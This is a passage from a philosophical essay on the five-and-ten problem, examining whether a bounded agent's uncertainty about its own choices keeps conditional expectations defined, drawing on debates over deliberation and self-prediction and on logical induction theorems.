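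Even for Bob, the argument does not establish premise 2. It shows that he cannot correctly predict his choice, but premise 2 requires that the agent not be certain of it. Bob could be certain that he will take the $10 and then take the $5 out of spite. Before he acted, his credence in taking the $5 would still have been 0, so the expectation conditional on taking it would have been undefined.

### Forecasts that need no simulation

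Both arguments set a high standard for prediction. An exact simulation reproduces a decision process in enough detail to get the outcome right every time. A simpler forecast relies instead on things such as habit, past choices or how obvious the choice is. It can take almost no time and may be very reliable, though it can be wrong.

Lloyd's paper describes a restaurant in Santa Fe where he and his wife had lunch for years. He always studied the menu at length and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife already knew what he would order, without simulating his brain. Lloyd tells the story to show that a choice can be inscrutable to the person making it and not to others, but he could have made the same forecast by remembering his previous lunches. Rummens and Cuypers give an example of a forecast based on character, in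 which someone predicts that a man will help his neighbour fix a shed. He does help, because he sees no good reason not to, and hearing the prediction need not change his mind.

The choice between five and ten dollars is about as easy to predict as a choice can be. A forecaster needs to know only that the agent wants money and can tell the bills apart. A choice between two careers might be hard to predict without going through most of the deliberation, and in that case the agent's limits give it some reason for uncertainty. The bounded-reasoner reply is therefore weakest for simple choices like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

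A defender can point out that a reliable forecast is not certain, and that the ratio formula works with any credence above zero. But premise 2 then depends on how the agent turns its evidence into credences.

Suppose a fault made an agent take the $5 on each of 1,000 past occasions, and its designers have since repaired the fault. The agent now forecasts its next choice from its record. If it uses the plain frequency, its credence is 1 in taking the $5 and 0 in taking the $10, so its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is undefined. If it uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, its credences are 1,001/1,002 and 1/1,002. If it also believes that each bill pays face value, its conditional expectations are $5 and $10, and it takes the $10. Both calculations are trivial, so the better result comes from the formula, not from more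 computing power.

An agent could also reach certainty by deduction: "I take whichever bill pays more, the $10 pays more, so I will take the $10." By then it has already compared the bills, so its certainty does no harm unless its code then calculates a conditional expectation for each bill. In that case it would get 0/0 for the $5, and the result would depend on how the code handles an undefined value.

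### Choosing without looking at the forecast

The defender's best answer is a version of Televan's selective blindness, in which the agent may forecast its own choice but doesn't use the forecast when comparing actions. Askell quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that it is always fallacious to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". In Joyce's version of expected utility, an agent weighs each outcome by its probability given the act and ignores the probability of the act itself.

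Ismael recommends something similar for anyone whose predictions affect what they predict. Such a person should treat their decision as a free variable, decide, and only then use the decision to work out what to expect. They can do this because a decision resembles a self-fulfilling prediction: whatever they decide, they cannot be wrong about having decided it. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a similar agent in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). A deterministic mechanism chooses among the agent's options, while the part that generates those options uses a theory in which the choice is still open.

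To protect an agent in the five-and-ten problem, a design must put the steps in the right order and also keep any forecast of the agent's choice out of the beliefs it uses to compare the bills. Those beliefs must not allow the agent to derive the forecast either. Deleting the sentence "I will take the $5" achieves little if the agent still has a record of 1,000 past choices and will consult it at the next step. The design also has to deal with forecasts from outside. If someone tells the agent, "You will take the $5, because the $10 is counterfeit," it should set aside the prediction and keep the claim that the $10 is counterfeit.

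The agent also cannot discard everything that links its choice to a prediction. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent needs to believe that if it takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen this and put the million inside. It has to keep that conditional belief while ignoring any forecast of which boxes it will take.

An agent with limited computing power still needs this separation, because without it the agent could predict its next choice from a simple tally of its past ones and run into the five-and-ten problem.

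The designer also has to decide where the conditional beliefs come from. If the agent calculates them with the ratio formula, every option needs a credence above zero, so something has to replace the forecast. The designer might give each bill a credence of one half. Alternatively, the agent could store its conditional beliefs directly and never divide by an act credence. It would then not need premise 2, but the designer would have to supply beliefs about what follows from an action that the agent may be certain not to take. Premise 5 was supposed to make a theory of such beliefs unnecessary.

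## Whether a person deciding can assign probabilities to her options

An agent that stores its conditional beliefs directly never has to divide by its credence that it will take a given act. Philosophers came to a similar idea by asking whether a person who is still deciding can have credences about what she will choose. Those who doubt it use Isaac Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

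Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim:

- **Weak thesis:** a person choosing among options does not assign any of them a probability of 0 or 1.
- **Strong thesis:** she does not assign them any probabilities at all.

Both theses are about what the person herself believes while she deliberates. They are separate from theses about outside predictors, such as the one in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that even full information about a free agent will not always be enough to predict what it will do.

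The bounded-reasoner reply requires the weak thesis, because under premise 2 every act credence is strictly between 0 and 1. The reply also requires a conditional credence given each option, such as how likely the agent is to get $10 if it takes the $10. The ratio formula derives these conditional credences from act credences, which don't exist if the strong thesis is true. Anyone who uses the slogan to support premise 2 therefore has to accept only the weak thesis or find another source of conditional credences.

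The weak thesis has many supporters. Carl Ginet argued in 1962 that it is conceptually impossible to know what one will decide before deciding it. On this view, someone who already knows what she will do is no longer deliberating. This does little to help the agent in the five-and-ten problem, though it may be right about the word "deliberating". An agent that becomes certain it will take the $5 has by definition stopped deliberating, and it still leaves with $5. Levi holds that an action is not available to a person who is certain she will not do it, although she may prefer it and be physically able to do it. An agent certain of taking the $5 would then have only one option, and it would make no mistake in taking it. This seems only to rename the failure, since the agent is still physically able to take the $10.

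### Betting on one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn gave an early argument for the strong thesis in 1977. It relies on the traditional way of measuring belief by betting. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. On the traditional view, this rate is also her credence in rain. It should stay the same if the price and the payout change in proportion.

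Bets on one's own choices do not behave like this. Suppose someone offers the agent in the five-and-ten problem a bet that it will take the $5. Without the bet, taking the $5 is worth $5 less than taking the $10. The bet therefore makes the $5 the better choice whenever its net gain, the payout minus the price, is more than $5:

| Price of bet | Payout if agent takes the $5 | Betting rate | Total from betting and taking the $5 | Best choice |
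|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30 | 0.67 | $15 | bet, take the $5 |
| $2 | $3 | 0.67 | $6 | no bet, take the $10 |
| $20 | $26 | 0.77 | $11 | bet, take the $5 |

The agent accepts the first bet and refuses the second, though both have the same rate. It also accepts the third, which offers worse odds than the second. No degree of belief explains this pattern, because the agent considers only the net gain. Spohn concluded that people have no betting rates for their own options, and so no credences in them.

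Rabinowicz objects that the agent should buy the $20 bet only if it is confident it will then take the $5. Spohn's argument seems to assume that the agent is certain it will act rationally. If the agent can also work out which action is rational, it knows what it will do, which contradicts the weak thesis.

The argument does not need this certainty. Suppose the agent only thinks it will probably buy an attractive bet and then act to win. Being offered a bet on taking the $5 then raises its credence that it will take the $5, so the offer changes the belief the bet is supposed to measure. But this version also raises a problem for beliefs about future choices, since a bet today on what someone will do next Tuesday gives her a reason to do it. Rabinowicz considers avoiding this problem by supposing that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it. This works for next Tuesday's choice, but not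 when she bets and chooses at the same moment, because she has no time to forget.

Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating person has no betting rates for her options, and concludes that credences are not betting rates. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) supports this with an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. He plainly has a credence about falling asleep, even though a large bet would lower it.

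Rabinowicz also describes a deal that would reveal an act credence without changing it. The agent commits to trading a bet at a set price, with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell, and judges the deal by the worse of the two cases. Suppose its credence in taking the $5 is 0.4 and the bet pays $10 if it does. At a price of $4, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero, so the commitment is acceptable. At $3, the agent would lose an expected $1 if it had to sell. Only a price that matches its credence is acceptable. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant about which side they will have to take, so the deal has little practical use.

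### Levi's argument

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reasons from what a theory of rational choice is for. Suppose the agent can buy, at some price p below $1, a bet that pays $1 if it takes the $10. It can now combine either bill with buying or refusing the bet:

- take the $10 and bet: $11 − p
- take the $10 without betting: $10
- take the $5 and bet: $5 − p
- take the $5 without betting: $5

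The first combination is best at every price below $1, so the agent's betting rate for taking the $10 is 1. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will take the $10. The weak thesis then implies that the $5 is not available to it. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, which leaves principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi thinks such principles must sometimes rule out something a person could have chosen, so he keeps the weak thesis and gives up act credences.

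Rabinowicz replied to earlier versions of this argument that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do each alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but will not accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, someone might be willing to take the $10 and bet that she will, yet refuse the bet by itself. Levi answers that his agent controls both parts of the combination, so it cannot have such doubts. To consider the bet by itself, the agent would have to treat its choice of bill as outside its control, and then it would not be deliberating about that choice.

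Hájek objects to a different step of the argument. Even someone certain that she will choose rationally may need time to work out which option is rational, and until she does, inferior options remain serious possibilities. If Levi has in mind an ideal reasoner that sees the answer immediately, that reasoner never deliberates, and Hájek suggests that the thesis should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation". His point about needing time is close to premise 1 of the bounded-reasoner reply, and it gives a good reason for uncertainty when a choice is hard. When the choice is between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, that reason applies only until she has compared them.

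Levi also corrects two points in Rabinowicz's account of his view. He rejects the weak thesis as Rabinowicz words it, partly because a person can be certain that she will choose exactly one of her options. His own version requires only that she regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that it is consistent with everything she fully believes. An event can be seriously possible and still have probability 0. For example, the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses could fail to converge to one half, though the probability of this is 0. Premise 2 needs the version Levi rejects, because the ratio formula gives 0/0 for an option of probability 0, even if the agent regards that option as a serious possibility.

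The other correction, concerning the strong thesis, is that Levi thinks a person can have act credences while she deliberates and does not claim that they are incoherent. He thinks she should not use them to calculate the expected values of her options, and that they are useless to her for anything else in deliberation.

### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn also argued that act credences serve no purpose, because people choose the act they like best, however probable it is. The arithmetic of the five-and-ten problem supports him to some extent, since the act credences cancel.

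Rabinowicz replies that a person can have probabilities for her options even if they are useless to her. She may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, and she still has that evidence when she starts deliberating. Her credence might also help her decide how much thought to give an unlikely option. In some problems it even affects the choice. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two towns, and Death, who predicts people's choices well, is waiting in one of them. As the man inclines towards one town, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other. Spohn answered that Rabinowicz is describing the process of deliberation, which decision theory was never meant to cover.

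James Joyce thinks that act credences, the probabilities a person assigns to her own options, are essential to agency. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) describes his model, in which a person's belief about what she will decide is self-fulfilling under the right conditions, so she does not need evidence for it in advance. As one option comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and she has decided once she is certain. Like Levi, Joyce does not use this confidence to compare the options, and he holds that a free agent may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do.

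If we apply Joyce's model to the two bills, the agent's credence that it will take the $10 rises because the $10 looks better. The agent becomes certain only after comparing the bills, so its certainty can't interfere with the comparison. But the model starts with an agent that already has sensible estimates of what each bill would bring. An agent that wrongly expected nothing from the $10 would become certain by the same process that it would take the $5, and that belief would also be self-fulfilling.

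Hájek's own objection to the strong thesis is that it would make credences behave strangely. Before dinner he can think there is a 50% chance that he will order red wine. On the strong thesis, this credence vanishes when he starts to deliberate and reappears when he has decided, though he may have learned nothing at either moment. Related credences would vanish too. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can have no credence about whether she will worry. He also points out that people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, since they can notice a slight inclination before anyone else.

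If Hájek is right, act credences are at least permissible, which removes one possible obstacle to premise 2. But he does not show that they stay away from 0 and 1, and they can get closer to those limits as people gain evidence about themselves. He says that someone certain of choosing the red wine is still able to choose the white. This describes the agent in the five-and-ten problem well, and the ratio formula gives such an agent no value for the option she is certain not to choose.

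Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. A satellite navigation system has no current route while it recalculates, and a detective has no current opinion on the butler's guilt while thinking through new evidence. Their main defence of the strong thesis is what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. A person asked whether she believes it is raining normally considers the weather, not her own mind. Similarly, when she asks herself what she is going to do now, she considers what there is most reason to do. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is deciding, the second question just repeats the first.

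A person can still carry a phone that predicts what she will choose for breakfast. Liu and Price grant that if the person and the phone count as one agent, that agent has credences about its own acts while it deliberates. They think that many disputes about the strong thesis depend on what people mean by "agent" and "credence". But the bounded-reasoner reply cannot settle the matter by definition. A program with a built-in forecaster resembles the person with the phone, and whether it gets into trouble depends on whether the forecast reaches the part of the program that compares the bills. Transparency may describe how a responsible person should treat the question of what she will do, but it does not prevent a program from consulting a forecast of its own choice.

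Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, objects that Hájek considers only easy choices, such as choosing a wine. Following Berislav Marušić, she describes someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If people can freely predict their own choices while deliberating, this person seems unable to resolve sincerely to run, as do people who marry or try to quit smoking against the odds. Vavova compares her with a runner whose place in the race depends on a lottery with a 30% chance of winning. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the runners themselves should not treat the two chances alike, because the first can decide not to give up, while the second cannot decide to win the lottery.

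Vavova thinks deliberation complicates prediction but leaves it possible, and she does not conclude that people should ignore their records. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can choose a calmer month and find support. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) has an example of the opposite mistake, in which a man who has come into money agrees that there are better uses for it but calmly predicts that he will gamble it away. He may have excellent evidence for this, but he seems wrong to treat his conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide.

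An agent that takes the $5 because it has predicted that it will is a little like the gambler, except that the gambler knows the alternative is better. The agent has either no estimate of the alternative's value or a bad one, so telling it to take responsibility for its choice would not help.

### Conditional credences without act credences

Spohn and Levi can give up credences about acts and still compare options, because the comparison uses only the probability of each outcome given each act. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that one can evidently have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. For example, someone can be sure that she would get wet if she went out, but have no view on how likely she is to go out. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn suggested this way of saving EDT, and that it requires changes to Richard Jeffrey's original version of the theory, which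 gave every act a probability.

Some sets of conditional credences determine an agent's credences about its own acts. In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent is 99% sure that the second box holds the million if it takes only that box, and 1% sure if it takes both. Suppose it is also 99% sure that it takes only that box if the million is there, and 1% sure if the million is not there. Let a be its credence that it takes only that box and m its credence that the million is there. Then m = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a) and a = 0.99m + 0.01(1 − m), and the only solution is a = m = 0.5. The agent therefore has a credence of 0.5 that it takes only that box, even though it did not form that credence directly. It can avoid this by keeping its credences about outcomes given acts and dropping those about acts given outcomes.

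Primitive conditional probabilities make the idea exact. Karl Popper devised axioms that treat P(B | A) as basic instead of defining it by a ratio. Mathematicians call functions that satisfy these axioms Popper functions. An ordinary probability is then a probability given something trivially true, and the two kinds obey a multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

When P(A) is above 0, dividing both sides of the rule by it gives the ratio formula. When P(A) is 0, the rule becomes 0 = P(B | A) × 0, which is true whatever P(B | A) is. So the conditional probability can have a value, but the act credence doesn't help determine it. Hájek, who has long argued against defining conditional probability by the ratio formula, would prefer EDT to use primitive conditional probabilities.

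An agent with a Popper function can be certain that it will take the $5 and also certain that it would get $10 if it took the $10. It then expects $5 from the first option and $10 from the second, so it takes the $10, contrary to its own forecast. The bounded-reasoner reply would no longer need premise 2, and it would not have to limit what the agent knows about itself.

But another agent can be certain that it will take the $5 and that it would get nothing if it took the $10. This agent takes the $5, and its beliefs satisfy the same axioms. They also meet Rabinowicz's requirement that conditional credences fit into some complete and consistent set of probabilities.

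Popper functions help with suppositions of probability 0 only when the agent still regards them as logically possible. For a logically omniscient agent that knows its own code, "I take the $10" may be a contradiction. Popper's axioms give every statement probability 1 on the supposition of a contradiction, so "I get $10" and "I get nothing" would both have probability 1.

The values therefore have to come from something else, which for a person is mostly her knowledge of money. She knows that a $10 bill is worth $10 to whoever holds it, and she did not learn this by studying her own decisions. A designer could give the same knowledge to an agent that models itself, using a model of the world that takes an action as input and returns a payoff, but this again separates the agent from the world in advance. If the agent has to derive the values from all its beliefs, including those about itself,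 it might reason that it would take the $10 only if something had gone badly wrong.

### If-then statements before the choice

Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that a deliberating person needs only material conditionals, even though every material conditional with a false antecedent is true. In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The right-hand tap is marked "c", which Bob takes to mean cold, though it stands for *caldo*, Italian for hot. He believes "if I turn on the left tap, I get hot water" and "if I turn on the right tap, I get cold water".

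Bonanno represents these beliefs by the possible worlds that Bob has not ruled out, each of which includes what Bob does and what happens. Bob believes a statement if it is true in all of those worlds. Here there are two. In the first he turns on the left tap and gets hot water, and in the second he turns on the right tap and gets cold water. "If I turn on the left tap, I get cold water" is true in the second world, because its antecedent is false there. It is false in the first world, so Bob does not believe it. He is wrong about the plumbing, but he does not believe any conditional about turning on a tap merely because he has ruled out its antecedent.

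This depends on Bonanno's explicit assumption that, before choosing, the person thinks she might take any of the available actions. The assumption is a version of the weak thesis without probabilities, and Bonanno defends it by citing Ginet, Levi and others on what deliberation is. It would also protect Jessica Taylor's robot, which likewise reasons with material conditionals.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that satisfies the assumption considers at least one world in which it takes the $10. If it gets $10 there, it cannot believe the spurious counterfactual "if I take the $10, I get nothing". Bonanno guarantees the $10 by also assuming that the action and the surrounding facts together determine the outcome, by a rule that holds in every possible world. Without that rule, the agent might get nothing in every world it considers where it takes the $10, and it would then take the $5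 while still considering both options possible. A further assumption, that the person's beliefs about the surrounding facts do not vary with her action, excludes the reasoning by which EDT recommends one box in Newcomb's problem.

Bonanno also considers what happens after Bob has settled on the left tap but before he turns it. Bob now rules out every world in which he turns on the right tap. If his conditionals are material, he therefore believes both that if he turns on the right tap he will get hot water and that if he does he will get cold. Bonanno instead reads "if I were to turn on the right tap, I would get cold water" as a restatement of what Bob believed before he chose. An agent that once regarded every option as open could do the same by saving a copy of its earlier beliefs. But if an agent works out from its code, before considering the $10, that it will take the $5, it has no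 such beliefs to save.

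## What logical induction shows about self-prediction

How soon a bounded agent becomes sure of its choice depends on how it assigns probabilities to facts it has not yet computed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with this, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) notes that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because an if-then statement with a true consequent is true. A perfectly coherent reasoner therefore has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

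Supporters of the bounded-reasoner reply are right to object to this assumption. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), logical omniscience even creates contradictions when an agent's environment can contain descriptions of the agent. Garrabrant and his co-authors proposed a weaker standard that a computer can meet. With this standard, we can check what happens to an agent's credences about its own acts when the agent reasons well but has limited computing power.

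### Beliefs as prices

A logical inductor gives every sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1, and revises these prices in stages called "days", with more computing time at each stage. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7.

A separate program, the deductive process, supplies proofs. On day n it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. It lists only statements that have been proved, and it can take a very long time to reach a particular theorem.

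A trader is a strategy that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, based on the prices up to and including that day's. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so they can't jump from heavy buying just below 50 cents to heavy selling at 50.

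A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with what the deductive process has proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then, and every later share is a sure gain of 50 cents. The trader's profit has no limit although it never risked more than $5, so this market is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never proves. If it buys 10 shares of one sentence at 20 cents and 10 of another at 30 cents, it pays $5. Once the deductive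 process proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10.

The criterion resembles a traditional argument for the laws of probability, on which anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Avoiding every Dutch book takes logical omniscience, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the criterion as a weak version of the same condition, in which a bookmaker with limited computing power must not be able to win arbitrarily large amounts without taking arbitrarily large risks.

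Spohn's objection to bets on one's own choices does not seem to apply here. The traders exist only inside the calculation, and the agent neither receives their winnings nor pays their losses. Their trades affect the agent's beliefs, but a bet that it will take the $5 doesn't make the $5 worth more to it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm gives each efficiently computable trader a budget and combines them all into one trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, however the sentences turn out. The combined trader's total gain is therefore at most $1, so neither it nor any of the traders in it can exploit the market. Such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which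 it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

A logical inductor is a fair test of the bounded-reasoner reply. An ordinary computer could run one, given enough time and memory, and on any day the deductive process has proved only finitely many theorems. If limited computing power is enough to keep an agent unsure of its choice, then an agent that gets its credences from a logical inductor should be unsure too.

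### An agent that always takes the $5

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem once a day. The agent is a deterministic program that reads the day's prices and then returns 5 or 10. Let Aₙ be the number it returns on day n. The prices are computable, so Aₙ is too, and "Aₙ = 5" is a mathematical sentence whose price is the agent's act credence for the $5.

Suppose the agent takes the $5 every day, perhaps because a rich trader sustains a false belief about the $10, as in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A theorem called provability induction determines what happens to its act credences. Let Pₙ(S) be the price of sentence S on day n, and let S₁, S₂, S₃, … be a list of sentences that some program can write out efficiently.

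- If every sentence on the list is provable, Pₙ(Sₙ) tends to 1 as n grows.
- If every sentence on the list is refutable, Pₙ(Sₙ) tends to 0 as n grows.

"Tends to 1" means that for any margin, however small, there is a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1.

The sentences "Aₙ = 5" meet the conditions. Each is quick to write, even if the agent's program is slow to run, because writing it only requires copying the program and filling in the day. Each is also provable, because a record of the program's run can serve as a proof of what it returns. So the agent's credence that it takes the $5 tends to 1. The sentences "Aₙ = 10" are refutable for the same reason, so its credence that it takes the $10 tends to 0.

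The same reasoning applies to an agent that makes the better choice and takes the $10 every day. Its credence in taking the $5 tends to 0, so its uncertainty also disappears in the limit.

The theorem is true because a trader could otherwise exploit the market. If the price of "Aₙ = 5" were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader with $1 could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the deductive process to confirm the choice, collect $1 and start again. It would gain at least 10 cents each time without ever risking more than the original dollar. The price can therefore be below 90 cents on only finitely many days, and the same argument works for any other price below $1.

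This trader bets that a pattern will continue, without running the agent's program. The results may take a very long time to arrive. Suppose the deductive process confirms the choice for day n only on day 2ⁿ. By day 1,000 it has confirmed just the first nine choices, and confirmation of the 1,000th is more than 10³⁰⁰ days away. The theorem still guarantees that the price of "Aₙ = 5" on day n tends to 1 as n grows. The pattern is far easier to learn for an agent that sees each of its choices as soon as it has acted.

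The agent also doesn't need a general proof that it always takes the $5. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. A logical inductor learns to expect one of those outputs for each input, because the claim can be proved for each input separately.

Simulating a decision takes at least as long as making it, but an agent can predict its decision sooner by extrapolating from earlier ones. On day n the agent has not yet compared the bills, so premise 1 of the reply holds, but the agent's credence that it will take the $10 is already close to 0.

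Postponing the reasoning doesn't keep the agent uncertain either. By a related theorem, the probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence comes to match the probability it expects to assign later. An agent that expects to be sure tomorrow that it will take the $10 is therefore nearly sure of it today.

### Choices that stay uncertain

Some choices remain uncertain however many days go by. A theorem on pseudorandom frequencies covers sentences whose truth follows no pattern that an efficient method can find. A list of sentences, each provable or refutable, is pseudorandom with frequency p if a proportion p of them are true in the long run and the same proportion holds in every infinite selection that an efficient method can pick out, even a method that uses the inductor's own prices. For such a list, the price Pₙ(Sₙ) tends to p. If the price kept dropping well below p, a trader could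 buy shares on those days and profit on average.

Suppose an agent takes the $5 on day n if a certain extremely remote digit of π is a 7, and takes the $10 otherwise. If no efficient method predicts these digits, its credences tend to 0.1 for taking the $5 and 0.9 for taking the $10. The ratio formula then works for both bills on all late days. But this agent is uncertain because it ignores what the bills are worth.

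An agent that chooses well can still be uncertain about its choice, depending on how it describes its options. Suppose that each day one envelope holds $5 and another holds $10, and a remote digit of π determines which is which. The agent works out the digit, spending far longer on it than any trader could, and then takes the envelope with the $10. Its credence that it will take the left-hand envelope tends to 0.5, while its credence that it will take the $10 tends to 1. In the original problem the agent can see which bill is which, so it doesn't have this source of uncertainty.

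An agent that acts against its own forecast also remains uncertain about its choice. In the talk *What would I do*, Garrabrant (2020) described an algorithm that goes left if its credence in going left is below one half, and otherwise goes right. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent following this rule takes the $5 if its credence in taking it is below one half, and otherwise takes the $10.

The paradox-resistance theorem applies to a sequence of sentences, one for each day n, where each sentence is provably true if and only if its own price on day n is below a fixed number p between 0 and 1. The price of each day's sentence on that day tends to p as n grows. For the contrary agent, "Aₙ = 5" is a sentence of this kind with p equal to 0.5, so the agent's credence in taking the $5 tends to 0.5. If its code used 0.8 as the threshold, its credence would tend to 0.8.

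If the price of "Aₙ = 5" were above 60 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could keep selling shares on those days and never have to pay out, because the agent would take the $10 each time. A trader could likewise profit by buying if the price were below 40 cents on infinitely many days. The same argument works for any fixed distance from 50 cents, so the price must converge to 50 cents. The agent's choice then depends on which side of 50 cents the price falls, but the price is too close to 50 cents for a trader with a continuous strategy to exploit the difference.

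The agent's choices look random, and Garrabrant suggests that an algorithm could use this method in place of a coin. The proportion of days on which the agent takes the $5 must come arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often, but it need not converge to one half. In between, the agent may take the same bill many times in a row.

This result strengthens the diagonal argument about Bob, the test subject who defies every forecast he sees. That argument left open that Bob could be certain he will take the $10 and then take the $5. If he gets his credences from a logical inductor, he can't keep making this mistake, because a trader would exploit it. His credences therefore stay well away from 0 and 1 in the long run. But they do so because Bob defies forecasts, and an agent that only wants money has no such tendency unless its designer adds a device such as the chicken rule.

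### What an agent knows about its own credences

A logical inductor also learns its own prices. Under the introspection theorem, if the price of a sentence is clearly inside some interval, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that the price is in that interval, and a probability close to 0 if the price is clearly outside it. The errors shrink to zero over time. The contrary agent, for example, becomes almost sure that its credence in taking the $5 is between 0.4 and 0.6, but it can't tell whether that credence is above or below 0.5.

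Introspection helps an agent predict its own choices when it makes them by consulting its credences. Suppose each day the agent can take a $5 bill or a voucher that pays $10 if some hard mathematical sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent takes the voucher when its credence in the sentence is above 0.5, since the voucher's expected value is then more than $5. The true sentences may follow no pattern, so the agent may never learn to predict what the vouchers are worth.

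The agent can predict its own choice much more easily, because "The agent takes the voucher" is provably equivalent to "the price of today's sentence is above 50 cents", and the agent has learned what its own prices are. On a late day, it is almost certain that it will take the voucher if that price is 80 cents, and almost certain that it won't if the price is 30 cents. It is uncertain only when the price is very near 50 cents, where the two options are worth nearly the same to it.

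An agent that chooses by comparing such estimates is thus unsure of its choice mainly when the estimates are almost tied. In the five-and-ten problem, they differ by $5 whether the agent values the $10 correctly or wrongly thinks that taking it would bring nothing.

Non-dogmatism, another property of logical inductors, does not supply what premise 2 needs. Under the non-dogmatism theorem, the price of a sentence tends to 1 only if the sentence is provable, and to 0 only if it is refutable. If the agent takes the $5 on day n, "Aₙ = 10" is refutable, because running the program shows that it is false, so the theorem does not keep its price above 0.

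The theorem may apply to a different sentence, "the agent takes the $5 every day". If this is true but has no general proof, its probability stays bounded below 1. The agent could then remain unsure whether it will ever take the $10, while being almost sure each day that it won't take it that day. But the conditional expectation it needs for today's choice uses only its credence about what it will do today.

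Non-dogmatism also applies only to the limit that prices converge to, not to the price on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if every price on day 23 is changed to 0, because a finite number of bad days doesn't give any trader unlimited profit. The algorithm they construct even gives a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences each day. So an agent's credence in taking the $10 could be exactly 0 at an early stage, before anyone has proved anything about its choice.

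"Logical Induction" avoids the undefined ratio 0/0 by setting every probability to 1 when it is conditional on a sentence with probability 0. An agent that assigns probability 0 to taking the $10 would then assign probability 1, given that it takes the $10, to getting $10 and also to getting nothing. The agent can't use these conditional probabilities to choose.

### The version of premise 2 that survives

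The theorems describe what happens in the long run, without specifying how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. Such a function could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which no algorithm can do. They call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions to work on.

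A defender of the reply can therefore say that real agents never reach the late days to which these results apply. That is a fair point about the algorithm, but an agent that tallies its past choices can learn a simple habit much faster. If it uses Laplace's rule of succession, its credence in taking the $10 falls below 1% after 99 days of taking the $5.

Premise 2, as the reply states it, is consistent with provability induction, because a credence can tend to 0 without reaching it. Logical induction rules out the stronger claim that unfinished thinking always keeps act credences some fixed distance from 0 and 1. They stay a fixed distance away for contrary agents and for choices that no efficient method can predict, but not for an agent with a settled habit of taking one bill.

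If an agent always takes the $5, its credence in taking the $10 may at best be above zero on any given day, but it becomes arbitrarily small over time. A credence above zero is enough to define the conditional expectation, but when that credence is small, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in prices. If the credence in taking the $10 is 0.3, an error of 0.0005 in the price of "I take the $10 and get $10" changes the conditional probability by less than 0.002. If the credence is 0.001, the same error changes it by 0.5.

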